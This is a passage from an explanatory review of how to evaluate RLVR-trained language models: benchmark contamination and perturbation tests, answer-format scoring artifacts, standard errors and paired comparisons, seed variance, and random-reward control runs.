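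New problems avoid much of this uncertainty, but the result can depend on which problems are used. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested Oat-Zero-7B, which its developers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards. It scored 28.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.7% for the untrained model, but on the 2025 AIME the two models scored 8.8% and 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting. On Minerva, however, the score rose from 17.3% to 34.4%, and the untrained model can recite almost none of Minerva's questions. Someone who tested only on AIME 2025 would have concluded that the training did not help with unfamiliar problems.

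Altering old problems keeps the skill being tested more nearly constant. If a problem asks for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), a simple change is to use other coordinates. A harder change is to ask for the shortest path between the original points that also touches the line y = 5. The wording is still similar, but the solver now has to reflect one of the points in the line before using the distance formula, which gives √205.

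In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of change to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve doctoral students wrote the new versions, making as few edits as possible while ensuring that every answer changed, and another annotator checked each version. The table shows accuracy for some of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
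| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B, problems from MATH's training set | 32.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| MetaMath-13B, problems from MATH's test set | 5.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |

MetaMath-13B is the clearest case of memorization. It lost 25 points after simple changes to problems from the public training set, but none after simple changes to problems from the test set. Qwen's 7.2-point drop after simple changes is weaker evidence, because chance alone could produce a difference that large between two independent sets of 279 problems.

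All the models did worse after hard changes, partly because the new problems are harder. Huang and colleagues therefore read a sample of 20 errors and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's to memorised methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar error on a question about three presenters at a round table of ten. In the original question, the chance that they sit together is 1/12. The altered question also fixes the order in which neighbours must speak, which lowers the chance to 1/36, but the model sometimes still answered 1/12.

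Other perturbation benchmarks mostly change numbers. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes one with six levels of numerical change. To test RLVR with any of these benchmarks, researchers would compare the gains from correct and random rewards on the original and altered problems. Huang and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show which gains from training would carry over to altered problems.

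A model can also pass the altered-numbers test even if the original problems leaked into its training data. *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately trained models on leaked GSM8K problems and found that their scores rose on freshly written versions too. In one of its interval estimates, the effect on fresh versions was 52% to 110% of the effect on the public ones. Comparing scores on public and fresh versions could therefore miss more than half of a leak's effect.

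### Many attempts, habits and other tasks

When comparing pass@k, researchers should give the trained and untrained models the same number of attempts and the same length limit. If the trained model solves problems that the untrained one practically never solves, and does so again in new attempts, it has gained more than reliability. On problems with partial credit, researchers can compare the trained model's usual score with the untrained model's best score in 16 attempts. On the generated arithmetic of Wu and colleagues at Fudan, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's usual score above its untrained best, but did not do so for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

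Researchers can track a model's habits by recording its code use, repetition, response length and answer format throughout training, then sorting the test problems by whether each habit changed. They can test whether a habit affects the gain by using a prompt to force it and, separately, a reward to discourage it, as Shao and colleagues did with code.

A gain on a transfer test can come from answer format as well as from a general skill, because both can carry over to a new task. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, used general multiple-choice tests to compare models that other groups had trained on mathematics with their untrained versions. On one science question, both versions of Qwen2.5-7B chose the right option. The trained model put it in a box, but the untrained model stated it in a sentence, so a program that reads only boxed answers marked the untrained model wrong.

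On 500 questions of this kind, that program measured a gain of 30.6 points. Lyu's own program, which reads clearly stated answers in either place, measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs. A third program, which also accepts an option written out on its own line, measured a gain of 1.0 point.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in format. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses in place of Lyu's program. But in a 32-billion-parameter pair, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, so researchers can't correct for format by subtracting a standard amount from every result. Lyu generated new outputs and chose the scoring programs, so these percentages don't apply directly to the gains that developers published. Rescoring saved outputs with a second program takes little compute and requires no new training.

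### How large a difference chance can produce

The *standard error* is the typical size of the error that chance produces in a score. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent problems, with one attempt at each, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points on 500 problems and 9.1 points on 30. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on 30 problems is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 68%.

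Part of this error comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If $x$ is the model's chance of solving a question, and the model attempts each question $K$ times, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)}.$$

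More attempts shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average of $x(1-x)$ is 1/6. The standard errors, in points, are then:

| Attempts per problem | 30 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 1.3 |

If a 30-question test happens to include several geometry problems that suit the model, every repetition includes them too. Repeating the test gives a more precise measure of the model's ability on those 30 questions, but not on a different 30. If the model gets the same questions right every time, the error stays at 9.1 points however often the test is repeated.

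Testing both models on the same questions helps more, because an unusually easy set raises both scores and much of the effect cancels in the difference. Suppose that on $n$ problems model A alone solves $b$ and model B alone solves $c$. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Problems that both models solve or both fail do not add to $b$ or $c$, so the error in the comparison is small when the models are similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 tasks. An unpaired comparison on HumanEval needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant, but pairing and averaging over many attempts can reduce that to between 2 and 4 points.

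Results also vary between training runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained models with three rewards, using three seeds for each, and tested them on 51,713 questions. The best scores within 180 steps were 30.1%, 26.4% and 24.9% with a reward for exact answers, and 31.3%, 28.3% and 31.8% with a reward for partial overlap with the right answer. The overlap reward did better on average, but comparing its worst run with the best exact-answer run would have reversed the order. Evaluating one trained model ten times can't reveal this variation, so researchers need several training runs as well as several evaluation seeds.

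### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains one model with correct rewards and another with random rewards, then tests both on 500 old and 500 new problems, with one attempt per problem. The figures are invented.

| Model | Old benchmark | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, original prompt | 50% | 30% |
| Untrained, better prompt | 65% | not tested |
| Trained with random rewards | 68% | 31% |
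| Trained with correct rewards | 72% | 38% |

Without pairing, the difference between any two scores in the same column has a margin of error of about six points. On the old benchmark, training with correct rewards raised the score by 22 points, but training with random rewards raised it by 18, and a better prompt raised it by 15 without any training. Chance could explain the 4-point difference between correct and random rewards.

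Pairing the two models' results on each problem might settle that comparison. If the correct-reward model solved 50 problems that the random-reward model missed, and the random-reward model solved 30 that the correct-reward model missed, the difference would be 4 points with a margin of error of 3.5. If the counts were 80 and 60, the difference would still be 4 points, but the margin would be 4.6 and the result would remain unclear.

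Random training may have helped on different problems than the better prompt did, and nobody has tested the trained models with that prompt, which might raise their scores too. The 22 points therefore can't be reliably divided into 15 for the prompt, 3 for random training and 4 for correct answers.

Training with correct rewards raised the score on the new problems by 8 points and left it 7 points above the score with random rewards. Both differences slightly exceed the margin. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends a correction when researchers compare more than two models. After the simplest such correction for three comparisons on the new problems, the 8-point gain would still be significant, but the 7-point lead would not.

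Each reward also has only one training run. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error on the 7-point lead would grow from 6 points to about 10. Five runs per reward would remove more than half of the error due to training. With only 30 new problems and one attempt at each, the margin would be about 24 points even before counting variation between training runs, and the test would be nearly useless.

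The researcher may conclude that most of the rise on the old benchmark doesn't depend on correct rewards, and that correct rewards probably added several points on the new problems. The second conclusion is provisional until the researcher tests the untrained model on the new problems with the better prompt. Training with random rewards raised the old score by 18 points and the new one by 1, which is only indirect evidence that the prompt matters less on the new problems.

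The results don't establish a new skill. The untrained model might solve the extra problems in one attempt out of five, in which case training made it more reliable. The results also don't prove that the old answers had leaked. The new problems are harder for the untrained model, and its usual methods may suit them less well.

### Why one test is not enough

A random-reward run can improve real performance, so researchers shouldn't dismiss a gain just because such a run reproduces it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, random rewards raised one OLMo 2 snapshot's average score even on newly generated problems. The paper suggests that the model may only have learned to produce correct responses more reliably, but counts even that as a capability.

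The control can also fail by chance, as half of that snapshot's runs did, or make the model worse, as random rewards did on the same study's questions about invented people and cities. If the control made the model worse, a training method that changed nothing would appear to help by comparison. Researchers therefore need to compare the main run with the untrained model as well as with the control.

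If a gain disappears on a clean benchmark, the model may have memorised the old one, or the new one may require a skill that the training did not cover. With the same method and correct rewards, an early OLMo 2 snapshot reached 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic word problems, although both tasks were new to it.

The case for a new skill is strong when the gain requires correct rewards, appears on new problems of the same kind, remains when the untrained model gets its best prompt, and includes problems the untrained model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts. A gain that meets only some of these conditions can still be useful.

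### Use of these controls in 2026

Some 2026 papers include the spurious-reward controls that Shao and colleagues recommend, or similar ones, though there is no known count of how many do. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), which extends RLVR to open-ended writing, uses a random reward as one baseline and compares training curves and compute use against it.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows how much such a control can change a conclusion. It trained an agent with an added prediction target, and also ran placebo versions with random targets. In runs with the same seed, success on familiar tasks was 42.9% without the addition, 68.6% with the real targets, 67.9% with random tokens and 87.1% with random words. Without the placebos, the gain of nearly 26 points from the real targets would have looked like evidence that the agent had learned something from their content.

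Other papers control for only part of the method. *Guided-RLVR* (October 2026) tested the parts of a new training method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 500-problem MATH set. Replacing a learned choice of tokens with a random one lowered pass@1 from 65.6% to 63.4%. This comparison tests whether the learned choice helps, but not whether the model needs correct rewards. With Miller's example values for a paired comparison and 16 attempts per problem, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so the 2.2-point drop could be due to chance.

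Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for RLVR papers that requires equal sampling budgets, at least three seeds, a count of unanswered questions and one clean benchmark, but not a random-reward run.
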